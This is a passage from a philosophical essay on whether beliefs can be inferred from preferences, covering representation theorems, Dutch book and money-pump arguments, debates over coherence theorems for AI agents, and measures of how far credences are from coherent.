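Now "middle" gets about −0.57, "left" gets 0 and "left or middle" gets 3. The gap between "left" and "left or middle" is more than five times the gap between "middle" and "left". This function ranks events in the same order as *p*, so an agent with these credences could still always prefer the bet on the more likely event. If *f* and *p* describe the same state of mind, only the order of the events is psychologically real.

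Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, gives a reason to prefer the usual scale. By Ramsey's ratio, if an agent's credence in an event is ⅔, the utility of a bet on it is two-thirds of the way from the worse prize's utility to the better prize's. On this view, we can measure credence from 0 to 1 because a bet's utility always lies between those of its prizes, and "twice as confident" makes sense because one bet can be twice as far along as another. This is a good reason to describe belief with *p* if the scale gets its meaning from belief's connection to preference. But a mind could still store *f* and convert it to *p* whenever it has to choose.

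### When preferences do not settle which event is more likely

Zynda's rival functions all rank events in the same order of likelihood. In the theory that Richard Jeffrey developed with the mathematician Ethan Bolker, functions that fit the same preferences can rank events differently. States, acts and outcomes are all propositions in this theory, and the agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities given that it is true.

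Suppose tomorrow will be sunny, cloudy or stormy. The following two assignments produce the same ranking.

| Proposition | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.25 | 2 | 0.375 | 1.33 |
| not stormy | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.875 | 0.57 |
| cloudy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| sunny or stormy | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| not sunny | 0.75 | −0.67 | 0.625 | −0.80 |
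| stormy | 0.25 | −2 | 0.125 | −4 |

Sun and storms are equally likely under the first assignment, but sun is three times as likely under the second. With desirability scaled so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0, the second assignment comes from the first by

*p*′(X) = *p*(X) × (1 + *c* × des(X)) and des′(X) = des(X) / (1 + *c* × des(X)),

where *c* is ¼ here. Multiplying the two equations shows that probability times desirability stays the same for every proposition. The new desirabilities keep the old order because *x* / (1 + *cx*) increases with *x* as long as 1 + *cx* is positive.

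The probabilities become unique if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because any *c* other than 0 would then give some proposition a negative probability. But it is hard to see why the probability of a storm should depend on whether the agent can imagine ever better and ever worse things. James Joyce proposed instead to add the agent's comparisons of likelihood as separate data, which makes the probabilities unique but means that belief is no longer derived from preference alone.

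### Redescribing the outcomes

An observer who can choose how to describe the outcomes can make any behaviour fit. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this point against Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (Ngo, 2019) develops the objection with the example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller's preferences seem circular if the outcomes are cities, but if the outcomes are whole histories of the world, the traveller may just like histories that contain a round trip.

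Allowing utility to depend on the whole history also makes it impossible to infer beliefs. Suppose every history in which the agent does what it actually does has a utility of 1, and every other history has a utility of 0. The agent's behaviour then guarantees a utility of 1 in every state, so it is optimal under every probability function. An agent that searches the left cup may be certain that the grape is there, or certain that it isn't.

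Ngo doesn't think the observer can solve this by allowing only momentary states of the world as outcomes. Someone may want to write a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, and no single moment shows whether the author succeeded. The traveller also returns to San Francisco older and with new memories, so strictly speaking never returns to the same state. We could group outcomes by the features that people consider important, but no coherence theorem requires this. Ngo therefore prefers to ask whether an agent is "goal-directed" in Shah's sense, which is openly subjective. Ngo later added that he was no longer confident his two definitions of coherent behaviour were useful, though he stood by the post's overall argument.

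Less drastic limits are often enough for measuring belief. The observer can fix the list of outcomes before seeing any choices and keep it the same across choices. The list must also allow the same outcome to be attached to different events, since Savage's comparison requires the same prize on both. The prize can be "a grape" but not "a grape found by searching left", which couldn't be the prize for searching right. If someone suggests that a chimpanzee searches left because it likes grapes from the left cup, the experimenter can, in plain view, put a grape under each cup and see whether the chimpanzee still goes left.

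An observer who splits an outcome in two should have evidence that the agent cares about the difference. Meacham and Weisberg describe shoppers who drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. Some of them may value the pleasure of a bargain, which would explain their choices. But if we count every habit and impulse as something a person wants, utility becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't explain, and the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial. John Broome is stricter and would distinguish two outcomes only if a rational agent could prefer one to the other. All these limits rely on assumptions about what the agent wants, or could reasonably want, that don't come from the choices under study.

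### Beliefs without preferences

Eriksson and Hájek imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes but believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2. Any probability function fits his preferences, because all outcomes have the same utility for him and so every act has the same expected utility, whatever the probabilities. If such a monk is possible, having a belief can't consist in having certain preferences.

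Elliott thinks it is a poor defence to answer that no one is really indifferent between the end of suffering and a kick in the shins, since the description of the monk contains no obvious contradiction. Christensen makes the case more plausible by starting from ordinary people. We already care about some things more than others, and we can imagine caring less and less about more and more things. Nothing suggests that we would end up with no beliefs.

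A better defence is that the monk would choose in the right way if he came to want something. A belief could then be a disposition to form preferences, which he may have without any preferences now. Christensen replies that the monk might be unable to form desires at all, or that whatever gave him desires might also change his beliefs.

Elliott accepts that the monk example refutes any theory that reduces belief to an agent's current preferences. He denies that it also refutes looser theories that give preference a special role. On such a theory, the monk might have beliefs without preferences because he is in the state that guides choices in ordinary people, even though it doesn't guide his. David Lewis argued similarly that a madman can be in pain even if his pain doesn't cause the usual behaviour, because he is in the state that causes it in other people.

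### Defining belief by preference

Ramsey and Savage took preferences to define belief, not just to be evidence of it. Patrick Maher, a more recent defender of their approach, called probability and utility "essentially a device for interpreting a person's preferences". Neth calls this view constructivism. If it is right, Representation Accuracy is true by definition, and Holmes still has his old credences after the blow to his head.

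One advantage of the view is that it gives a clear meaning to numbers that introspection can't supply. People can tell that they are more confident of sunrise than of rain, but not that their confidence in rain is 0.62 rather than 0.64. Ramsey doubted that feelings of conviction could measure degrees of belief, and thought that what matters is belief as a basis for action. Christensen also offers a charitable reading that treats the definition as scientific rather than as a stipulation about words. We explain why someone sells a stock by saying that he has become more confident that its price will fall. If beliefs are the states that combine with desires to produce choices, it may be part of their nature to do so in the way expected utility theory describes.

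Christensen's main objection is that beliefs affect more than choices. Someone may come across well at a party because she is confident people will like her, and an athlete may do badly because he expects to fail. Low confidence of getting a job makes a person sad, and growing confidence that a stranger is in the house makes them afraid. Patients who believe they are taking effective medicine often get better, and this doesn't seem to involve a choice. An interpretation that explains Ann's preferences perfectly but makes nonsense of her fears and inferences might therefore describe her beliefs less well than one that fits her preferences slightly worse.

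The same beliefs affect both how we bet and what we fear. If they didn't, it would be hard to explain why people who are more willing to bet that there is an intruder are usually also more afraid. So restricting the theory to belief as a basis for action doesn't answer the objection. The objection counts against defining belief entirely by its link with preference, but it doesn't show that preferences are poor evidence of belief.

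### Using preference to measure belief

On the view Neth calls realism, a credence is distinct from its effects, and we can detect it through them, as a thermometer detects temperature through the expansion of a liquid. A realist can accept Holmes and the monk as cases where choices fail to indicate credences. Choices can then be good evidence of credences even if Representation Accuracy is false as a universal principle.

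Elliott defends a version in which belief's effect on preference is still more important than its other effects, because it explains why we can measure belief in numbers at all. He concedes that Ramsey's formula doesn't fit people exactly. But he observes that most alternatives to expected utility theory keep its basic structure and add something to it, such as an attitude to risk, and tend to have the formula, or something close to it, as a special case.

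Meacham and Weisberg see little value in the claim that people approximately satisfy expected utility theory's conditions on preferences, and that their real credences and utilities are approximated by those of some nearby set of preferences that satisfies the conditions exactly. If "approximately" is loose enough, this is bound to be true. To be interesting, they argue, the theory should describe people better than any other theory at the same level of abstraction, but psychologists have theories that predict human choices more accurately. The theory's new claim, that people's willingness to stake utility rises in proportion to their credence, appears to be false. The weaker claim that people tend to stake more on what they think more likely was already common knowledge.

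This objection is strong against defining belief as the inferred probability, but the inferred probability can still be a useful measure of belief without being exactly proportional to it. If an agent squares probabilities, as in the example of Buchak's theory, and the bet pays the better prize if the event happens, then a Ramsey ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a probability of 0.3. An observer can find out how the agent transforms probabilities by offering it bets with known chances, much as one calibrates a thermometer in ice and boiling water. The observer must then assume that the agent treats its own credences the same way as stated chances, but Ann may not, because she dislikes unknown chances.

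### Taking only the comparisons as real

Neth suggests a position between these two, on which Ann really does treat some events as more likely than others, and we can detect this through her bets, but a probability function is just a convenient way to describe these comparisons. Zynda responded similarly to his own example, proposing that only the features shared by all the belief functions that fit an agent's preferences are real, so nothing in the agent's mind corresponds to the choice between *p* and *b*.

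This position has the advantage of explaining both why the numbers are useful and why they seem arbitrary. Meacham and Weisberg object that it leaves out too much. If only the order is real, Ann can't think one thing *much* more likely than another, and she can't be more confident of rain than Ben is. They also think the size of the difference affects behaviour. Someone who considers two events almost equally likely may bet on the less likely one out of habit, but wouldn't do so if the difference were large.

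Neth can answer some of this because his version assumes that the agent also compares events with finely divided ones, such as sequences of coin tosses. Six tosses have 64 possible sequences. Ann thinks rain is much more likely than snow if she considers rain more likely than getting any one of 60 given sequences, and snow less likely than getting any one of 3. If Ben also accepts that the coin is fair, we can compare his confidence with hers. This doesn't work for an agent that ranks only three cups.

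The problem in the exchange-rate example remains even if an observer infers only comparisons of likelihood, not numerical probabilities. Ann considers the two rates equally likely and Ben doesn't, but they make the same choices. The observer therefore has to know whose utilities vary with the state to infer these comparisons from their bets.

### Starting from something other than preference

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems are the wrong foundation for decision theory. They argue that if Representation Accuracy is an empirical claim, we have no evidence for it, because it concerns agents with perfectly orderly preferences and we have never observed one. If it is true by definition, it concerns "credences" that real people don't have, since their preferences violate the theorems' conditions. As Resnik pointed out, any agent that does have them would need no advice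 to maximise expected utility.

Christensen tries to keep the theorems by replacing Representation Accuracy with a norm called Informed Preference. Under this norm, an ideally rational agent prefers a desirable prize on B to the same prize on A exactly when it considers B more probable. Because the norm describes only ideally rational agents, real people can have beliefs that don't match their preferences. Many people who have never heard of the additivity of probabilities would accept the norm. Christensen argues that, together with Savage's conditions, it requires a rational agent's credences to be coherent.

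Meacham and Weisberg reply that Informed Preference supports only the conclusion that the agent's ranking of events should be a qualitative probability, because an agent whose credences are given by *f* also satisfies the norm. They find the argument for this conclusion unappealing too, because they consider de Finetti's additivity condition more plausible than the preference conditions used to derive it.

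They would rather treat credence and utility as theoretical notions that come from everyday talk of confidence and desire, and leave psychology to find out what these are and how they behave. The rules of decision theory would then have to be defended in the way ethical principles are, by their advantages and drawbacks and by how well they fit our judgments about cases. Kenny Easwaran proposed a more formal alternative in 2014. He takes an agent's probabilities and utilities as given and works out which preferences are rational. He starts from the principle that an agent should prefer an act that is better in every state, then adds conditions under which the agent should be indifferent between acts.

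Both approaches avoid Representation Accuracy, but neither shows what an agent's credences are. With people, an observer can use what they say, fear and infer, as well as what they choose. With the chimpanzee at the cups, the observer has much less evidence besides its choices, so attributing a credence to it requires an assumption about how its beliefs affect its choices.

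## Whether incoherent choices are costly

If incoherent choices lose an agent money or other things it wants, that is some reason to expect capable agents to be coherent, even before we observe their choices. Suppose Ann will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow for $0.60, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't for $0.50. If a bookmaker sells her one of each, she pays $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains, so she is certain to lose $0.10.

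| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Ann pays for both tickets | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| Rain ticket pays | 1.00 | 0 |
| No-rain ticket pays | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ann's balance | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Ann loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets a sure loss, or a Dutch book, when each bet is acceptable to the agent but together they lose money in every state. If Ann had priced both tickets at $0.45, the bookmaker would have bought both from her for $0.90 and collected $1. She avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to $1.

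### De Finetti's theorem

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a recipe like this for each axiom of probability. If Ann's price for a ticket is negative, she will pay someone to take it and may also have to pay out on it. If she prices a ticket that is certain to pay $1 at $0.90, the bookmaker buys it and gains 10 cents. In the earlier example of the grape under one of three cups, she violates additivity if she prices "left" at $0.50, "middle" at $0.30 and "left or middle" at $0.70. The bookmaker sells her the two single-cup tickets for $0.80 and buys the combined ticket from her for $0.70. The payouts cancel wherever the grape is, so she loses 10 cents.

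De Finetti proved a general result, which Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, states for any finite list of events E₁, …, Eₙ. Write *q*(Eᵢ) for Ann's price for a $1 ticket on Eᵢ, and *b*ᵢ for the number of these tickets she buys, which is negative if she sells. Let Eᵢ(s) be 1 if Eᵢ happens in state s and 0 if it doesn't. Her balance in state s is then

B(s) = Σ *b*ᵢ × (Eᵢ(s) − *q*(Eᵢ)), summed over all the events.

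By de Finetti's theorem, the numbers *b*ᵢ can be chosen to make B(s) negative in every state if and only if no probability function gives each event on the list a probability equal to its price.

The theorem refers to extending the prices because Ann may not have priced every event. Suppose she prices only "left" at 0.50 and "left or middle" at 0.40. She hasn't made an addition error, since she hasn't priced "middle", but a probability function with these values would have to give "middle" a probability of −0.10. The bookmaker sells her the bet on "left" for 50 cents and buys the bet on "left or middle" from her for 40 cents. She loses 10 cents wherever the grape is, and another dollar if it is under the middle cup.

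One half of the theorem is easy to prove. If a probability function *p* matches Ann's prices, her average gain on each ticket, weighted by *p*, is *p*(E) − *q*(E) = 0, so her average gain on any combination of tickets is also 0. If she lost money in every state, that average would be negative, so she can't suffer a sure loss.

The other half uses geometry. Each state is a point whose coordinates are the tickets' payouts. Rain is the point (1, 0), and no rain is (0, 1). The prices that match a probability function are the weighted averages of these points, which form the line between them. Ann's prices, (0.60, 0.50), lie off the line. The nearest point on it is (0.55, 0.45), which is 0.05 lower in both coordinates, so the bookmaker should sell her equal numbers of the two tickets. With more events, the line becomes a solid shape, but a flat surface still separates it from any point outside,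 as in Konek's proof for rankings. The tilt of the surface gives the number of each ticket to trade. Both the distance to the shape and the size of the guaranteed loss can measure incoherence.

### From prices to credences

The theorem is about prices. To conclude that Ann's credences should be coherent, we need further premises:

- Her credence in an event fixes a single price at which she will both buy and sell tickets on it.
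- If she finds each of several bets acceptable alone, she finds them acceptable together.
- Someone will offer her the losing combination.
- A dollar is worth the same to her whatever happens and however much she has already won or lost.

Real traders rarely buy and sell at a single price. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, admits that a bookmaker would be crazy to do so. If someone who may know more about the weather wants to buy a rain ticket, that is evidence of rain. Ann may also set different prices because she dislikes risk. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.5 and she squares probabilities, as in the example of Buchak's theory. If her utility is proportional to money, she will pay at most $0.25 for either ticket and will sell either for no less than $0.75. No combination of trades at these prices gives her a sure loss. In general, she can avoid sure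 losses without assigning one exact number to each event, as long as some probability function fits between her buying and selling prices.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter consider a situation where Ann has no such freedom. She must post one price for each ticket, and an opponent decides how many to trade and in which direction. Posting incoherent prices then does seem foolish, at least if the opponent wants to profit. But the prices she ought to post may not be her credences. Suppose she has a credence of 0.5 that the ten-thousandth digit of π is even, and her opponent can calculate it. If she posts 0.5, she is certain to lose 50 cents per ticket, whereas if she posts 0 or 1, she may be right and lose nothing. A credence of 0.5 still seems to fit her evidence better than certainty either way.

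The premise about combining bets fails for a traveller who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus. She might stake $2 on either of two bets but not on both, because losing both would leave her without the fare. The usual reply is to make the payoffs in utility instead of dollars. Her bets are then worth the sum of their separate values if she ranks them by expected utility, but it isn't clear why someone with incoherent credences has to rank them that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of how much the argument presupposes here.

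Ann may also never meet a clever bookmaker, or may refuse to bet. She could even make money, because someone might buy both of her original tickets from her for $1.10 and collect only $1. Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and asks why a possible sure loss should count against incoherence if a possible sure gain doesn't count for it. He answers by considering all the bets that an agent finds fair or favourable, not just the fair ones. Someone with credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would gladly buy the two tickets at $0.45 each, and would be certain to make 10 cents. So both coherent and incoherent agents can make sure gains, but only incoherent agents can be led into a sure loss by these bets. This difference gives a reason to count the possible loss against incoherence, though it doesn't make losses any more likely.

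De Finetti suggested keeping the stakes small so that no bet would change Ann's wealth enough to affect how much she values a dollar. But Ramsey had already noticed that people may not bother with very small sums. Small stakes also don't help if a dollar is worth more to her in some states than in others, as it was to Ben in the exchange-rate example. Her prices could then differ from her credences even if they were coherent and no one could exploit them.

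Ramsey's remark about clever bettors suggests a different reading of the argument. He wrote that if someone broke the laws of probability, his choice would "depend on the precise form in which the options were offered him". Ann, for example, values a guaranteed dollar at $1 when it is offered directly but at $1.10 when it is offered as two tickets. On this reading, the fault is in how she values her options, and it remains even if she refuses to bet or meets a generous bookmaker.

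Some violations don't involve two valuations of the same thing. Someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved may be 90% confident that it is true, and this single credence breaks the rules. Christensen has tried to locate the fault in the credences themselves. He considers "simple agents", who care only about money and value every dollar equally, and argues that incoherent credences would justify such agents in taking bets that are sure to lose. He reasons that if the credences are faulty in simple agents, they are faulty in everyone. The Encyclopedia objects that the losing bets come from a simple agent's credences and preferences together, so we can't assume that the credences alone are at fault. I find this objection hard to answer.

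### Comparisons without numbers

An agent that only ranks events by likelihood has no betting prices to exploit. In *Pragmatic Considerations on Comparative Probability*, Icard (2016) gives an argument that applies to such agents. It is related to sure-loss arguments but uses dominance, where one set of acts dominates another if it does better in some state and worse in none. Icard proves that an agent's preferred acts leave it systematically open to dominance if and only if no probability function can represent its comparisons.

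Ann's ranking of the five horses can cost her money. The four tickets she took pay the same total as the four she turned down, so free swaps would leave her no worse off. But if she prefers the tickets she took, she should be willing to pay a little for each swap. At a cent each, she ends up 4 cents poorer in every state.

An agent whose ranking agrees with a probability function can avoid a sure loss. Each swap to a strictly preferred $1 ticket raises its expected winnings, in dollars, by the difference between the two tickets' probabilities of winning. If every fee it pays is less than the smallest such difference, its swaps have a positive expected gain overall, so they can't lose money in every state.

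The argument still needs the premise about combining bets. Suppose Ann makes her choices about Ellsberg's urn by the worst-case rule. She holds "black" and "red or yellow", which together pay exactly one prize whatever the colour. Someone offers to replace her "black" bet with "red" for a cent. She would then get two prizes on red, one on yellow and none on black. Her lowest expected number of prizes would be 2 × ⅓ + ¼ = 11⁄12, which is less than the one prize she is sure of now. So she refuses, although she prefers "red" to "black" when she holds nothing else. A bookmaker could exploit her only if she considered each swap in isolation.

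### The complete class theorem

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem concerns whole policies instead of single bets. Suppose a grape is under one of two cups, and half a grape has a utility of 0.4.

| Policy | Grape under left cup | Grape under right cup |
|---|---|---|
| Search left | 1 | 0 |
| Search right | 0 | 1 |
| Take the half grape | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Toss a fair coin to pick a cup | 0.5 | 0.5 |

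In both states, tossing the coin is better than taking the half grape. No probability function makes taking the half grape the best choice either, because one of the cups always has a probability of at least 0.5. If half a grape had a utility of 0.6 instead, no policy would dominate taking it, and it would be the best choice for any probability of the left cup between 0.4 and 0.6.

The theorem generalises this to any finite number of states and acts. A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability function that gives every state a positive probability. If policies also specify what to do after each possible observation, an agent following an undominated policy acts as if it updated these probabilities on what it observed. The proof again uses geometry. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are its utilities in the different states, and random mixtures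 of policies fill in the space between the points. An undominated policy lies on the outer edge of the resulting shape, and the tilt of a flat surface touching the shape there gives the probabilities.

The theorem doesn't require a bookmaker, but it assumes a lot about the agent. The agent must have utilities for the outcomes, so its preferences among them must be complete and transitive. It must rank gambles with known chances by expected utility, or the coin toss would not be worth 0.5. It must also be able to randomise, and the chance of each observation in each state must be given. The theorem then supplies probabilities that fit the agent's policy. These may not be unique, and they may not be the agent's beliefs. A chimpanzee that takes the half grape only because it always takes food it can see would fit the theorem as well as one that had weighed up the cups.

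### Whether the theorems apply to preferences

An agent can have perfectly coherent credences and still have incoherent preferences. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, so he ends up with his original slice and one penny less. Philosophers call this a money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson uses such pumps to defend the conditions of expected utility theory as requirements of rationality.

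Yudkowsky argues more broadly that if an agent isn't wasting anything it wants, we can view it as assigning consistent utilities and probabilities. This claim has been influential in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that studies what capable agents must be like. Suppose Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades all 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. This couldn't have happened if she had traded at consistent rates.

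He extends the argument to risk with a version of the Allais choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose Ann has these preferences, and a coin toss decides whether she gets nothing or plays one of the first two gambles. A switch determines which one, and it starts on the certain million. Before the toss, she pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If she wins the toss, she pays another penny to switch back. Either way, she ends up with less money than if she had left the switch alone.

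Ann loses money only if she doesn't look ahead. If she foresees that she will switch back, she has no reason to pay the first penny, so she wastes nothing, though she may wish she could lock the switch. Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs, and cites the complete class theorem as the real argument. He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much calculation. He claims that if humans can't see a powerful AI wasting anything, it will look coherent to them.

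The philosopher Elliott Thornley replies that there are no coherence theorems, meaning proofs that any agent we can't represent as maximising expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy. Savage's theorem isn't about dominated strategies. De Finetti's theorem involves a sure loss, but it constrains only credences. The complete class theorem involves dominance, but it assumes complete preferences. So none of them shows that an agent with incomplete preferences is liable to pursue a dominated strategy.

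Suppose Ann has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her wedding album, and adding a dollar to the egg doesn't change this. She owns the egg and the dollar. She could swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone. Neither swap would go against her preferences, but she would have lost a dollar. She can avoid this by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She would then keep the album rather than swap it for the egg. Thornley argues that this policy protects her from every money pump against incomplete preferences. It also never makes her act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which trades are coming. If the first swap would leave her with only options she likes less than what she gave up, she would foresee this and not make it.

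In *Why not subagents*, John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to commit in advance to certain trades, which in effect completes their preferences. Their example is an agent that prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but can't rank anchovy against either. If it makes only trades it strictly prefers, it will keep a mushroom pizza even when it could have swapped it for anchovy and then for pepperoni. Thornley answers that the agent could instead compare whole sequences of trades, reject any that leads to something worse than another available sequence would, and choose freely among the rest. It would then get the pepperoni without completing its preferences.

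Wentworth objects that real agents rarely know which trades they will be offered. Thornley suggests treating a possible later trade as a lottery. If there is a 50% chance that the agent will be offered pepperoni for anchovy, and it would accept, then choosing anchovy now gives it equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy. The agent can compare that lottery with mushroom. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent, but even this depends on which trades are likely. Suppose the designer must commit the agent to A or to B. If choosing A would forgo an improved A in half of cases, and choosing B would forgo an improved B in the other half, the agent misses an improvement half the time either way.

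*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* supports Thornley's side with theorems on how agents with incomplete preferences can avoid dominated strategies. One commenter replied that the article's proposal merely completes the preferences at the very start. Another made a similar point about Thornley's rule, under which each choice adds a preference that limits later ones. Thornley agreed, but said that the process might take a very long time or never finish. In a single sequence of trades, an agent that follows the rule behaves like some agent with complete preferences, so an observer would have to watch it in several situations to find the gaps in its preferences.

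Part of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* also applies the term to results that map coherent decisions or beliefs onto a mathematical structure, which would include Savage's theorem. The disagreement about incomplete preferences remains under either definition. Incomplete preferences can still have a mathematical structure. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) removes completeness from Anscombe and Aumann's conditions and finds that a convex set of expected utilities, in which utility may depend on the state, represents the agent's preferences. At least one member of the set is an ordinary pair of a probability function and a utility function.

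### A theorem without bets

*A simple toy coherence theorem* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes an agent that moves from state to state in a fixed number of steps, with no trades or bookmakers. The agent always knows where each move will lead, and only the final state has any value. Suppose the agent can move between any of three rooms at every step, but always stays where it is. Staying in a room is optimal only if that room is at least as good as the other two. The agent's policy can therefore be optimal for every starting room only if all three rooms are equally good.

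More generally, if a policy sometimes chooses A when B is available and sometimes B when A is available, it can be optimal only if A and B lead to equally good final states. Wentworth and Lorell prove that if such inconsistencies link all the final states, the policy can be optimal only if all those states have equal value. They also prove the converse. In the approximate version of the result, if the policy comes within a small amount ε of the best achievable value, inconsistent choices between A and B imply that their values differ by at most ε.

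The theorem answers the objection that any behaviour is optimal for some utility function, because it allows values only for final states and not for whole histories. But it doesn't show that an agent with incomplete preferences loses anything. Suppose Ann won't trade the egg for the album, the album for the egg (with or without a dollar), or the egg and the dollar for the album. Her choices are optimal only if all three outcomes are equally good, yet she never ends up with an outcome when she could have had one she strictly prefers. Wentworth and Lorell would say that coherence concerns the preferences her choices reveal, while Thornley treats her lack of a preference as a real fact about her.

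The theorem also involves no uncertainty, so it says nothing about probabilities. The results therefore support different conclusions about belief and preference.

| Result | What it shows about beliefs | What it shows about preferences |
|---|---|---|
| De Finetti's theorem | prices that avoid a sure loss fit a probability function | nothing |
| Icard's theorem | comparisons that avoid dominance fit a probability function | nothing beyond bets on events |
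| Complete class theorem | an undominated policy fits some probability function | nothing, since it assumes utilities |
| Wentworth and Lorell's theorem | nothing | some policies fit no unequal values for final states |

### A pressure toward coherence

Grace (2021) argues in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that incoherence gives capable agents a reason to change, without claiming that they must be coherent. An agent may notice that it is wasting something and revise its preferences. Designers and selection processes may favour agents that waste less, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

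In her example, an assistant program buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for limiting the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for less than the original membership offered. If the program values its user's money and access to the gym but weighs them differently each time, it has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that makes this sequence optimal.

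Grace expects agents that become coherent to keep preferences close to their original ones. An agent that will trade a red ball for anything from ten to fifteen blue balls is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting some elaborate sequence of trades. She says she doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is. Humans still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years, and correcting an inconsistency has drawbacks. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that the pressure applies only to creatures that have preferences their choices might thwart.

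Losses can push an agent's prices towards accuracy as well as coherence. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and Ann trades one ticket of each kind every day with someone who knows this. At her original prices of $0.60 and $0.50, she loses 10 cents a day on average. If she changed her prices to $0.90 and $0.10, they would be coherent, but the other trader would sell her rain tickets and buy no-rain tickets from her, and she would lose 80 cents a day on average. At $0.50 each, she would break even on average. An agent that learns to price events accurately also becomes coherent, because the frequencies of rain and no rain add up to 1.

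## Measuring how far numerical judgments are from coherent

Ann's prices of $0.60 for the rain ticket and $0.50 for the no-rain ticket expose her to a sure loss. Prices of $0.99 and $0.98 would too, and they look much worse, but de Finetti's theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases. An incoherence measure does, by assigning a number that is zero for coherent judgments and grows with their distance from coherence.

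From now on, we treat Ann's prices as her credences, 0.60 in rain and 0.50 in no rain. One common measure of her incoherence uses the size of the loss that a bookmaker can guarantee, and another uses the distance from her credences to the nearest coherent ones.

### Guaranteed loss

If Ann buys a thousand tickets of each kind instead of one, her sure loss grows from 10 cents to $100, but her credences are no worse than before. The loss therefore has to be divided by something that reflects the size of the bets. In *Two Measures of Incoherence* (1998), Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane treat each bet as an investment by both parties and divide the sure loss by the amount one side or the other has invested. Their *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models* (1999) applies such rates to agents with separate buying and selling prices.

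Suppose the amount invested in a bet is the most a person could lose on it. Ann could lose $0.60 on one ticket and $0.50 on the other, so her rate of loss is 0.10 / 1.10, or about 0.091. The bookmaker could lose $0.40 on the rain ticket and $0.50 on the no-rain ticket, so the same 10 cents is a rate of profit of 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.111. *Measures of incoherence* (2002) adds a neutral viewpoint. One neutral method divides the 10 cents by the total stake, which is $2 for the two $1 tickets, and gives 0.05. Another divides it by the largest single stake and gives 0.10. In each case, the bookmaker chooses the bets that make the rate as high as possible, which for Ann means equal numbers of the two tickets. Schervish and colleagues compare several of these definitions to find a plausible range for the degree of incoherence.

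Andrews uses the total stake, in a measure intended for the probabilities that language models state. In the notation used for de Finetti's theorem, where Ann buys *b*ᵢ tickets on event Eᵢ at a price of *q*(Eᵢ),

L(*q*) = the maximum over *b* of the minimum over s of Σ *b*ᵢ × (*q*(Eᵢ) − Eᵢ(s)), subject to Σ |*b*ᵢ| ≤ 1.

The first sum is the bookmaker's profit in state s. The bookmaker looks for the bets that maximize profit in the worst state, without staking more than one dollar in total. This is a linear program, so a computer can solve it in time polynomial in the number of events and states. If Ann buys half a ticket of each kind, the bookmaker makes 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0.05 whether or not it rains.

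### Why the loss equals an error

To check that no cleverer set of bets does better, take any probability function *p*. The bookmaker's profit in the worst state can't be higher than the average profit weighted by *p*, which is

Σ *b*ᵢ × (*q*(Eᵢ) − *p*(Eᵢ)).

Since the total stake is at most 1, this average can't be higher than the largest gap between *q* and *p* on any event. The guaranteed profit is therefore at most the largest gap between *q* and any coherent assignment *p*. The coherent pair (0.55, 0.45) differs from Ann's credences by 0.05 on each event, so the guaranteed profit is at most 0.05. Betting half a ticket of each kind achieves this profit, so L(*q*) is exactly 0.05.

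The lowest ceiling always equals the highest guaranteed profit:

L(*q*) = the minimum over *p* of the maximum over *i* of |*q*(Eᵢ) − *p*(Eᵢ)|.

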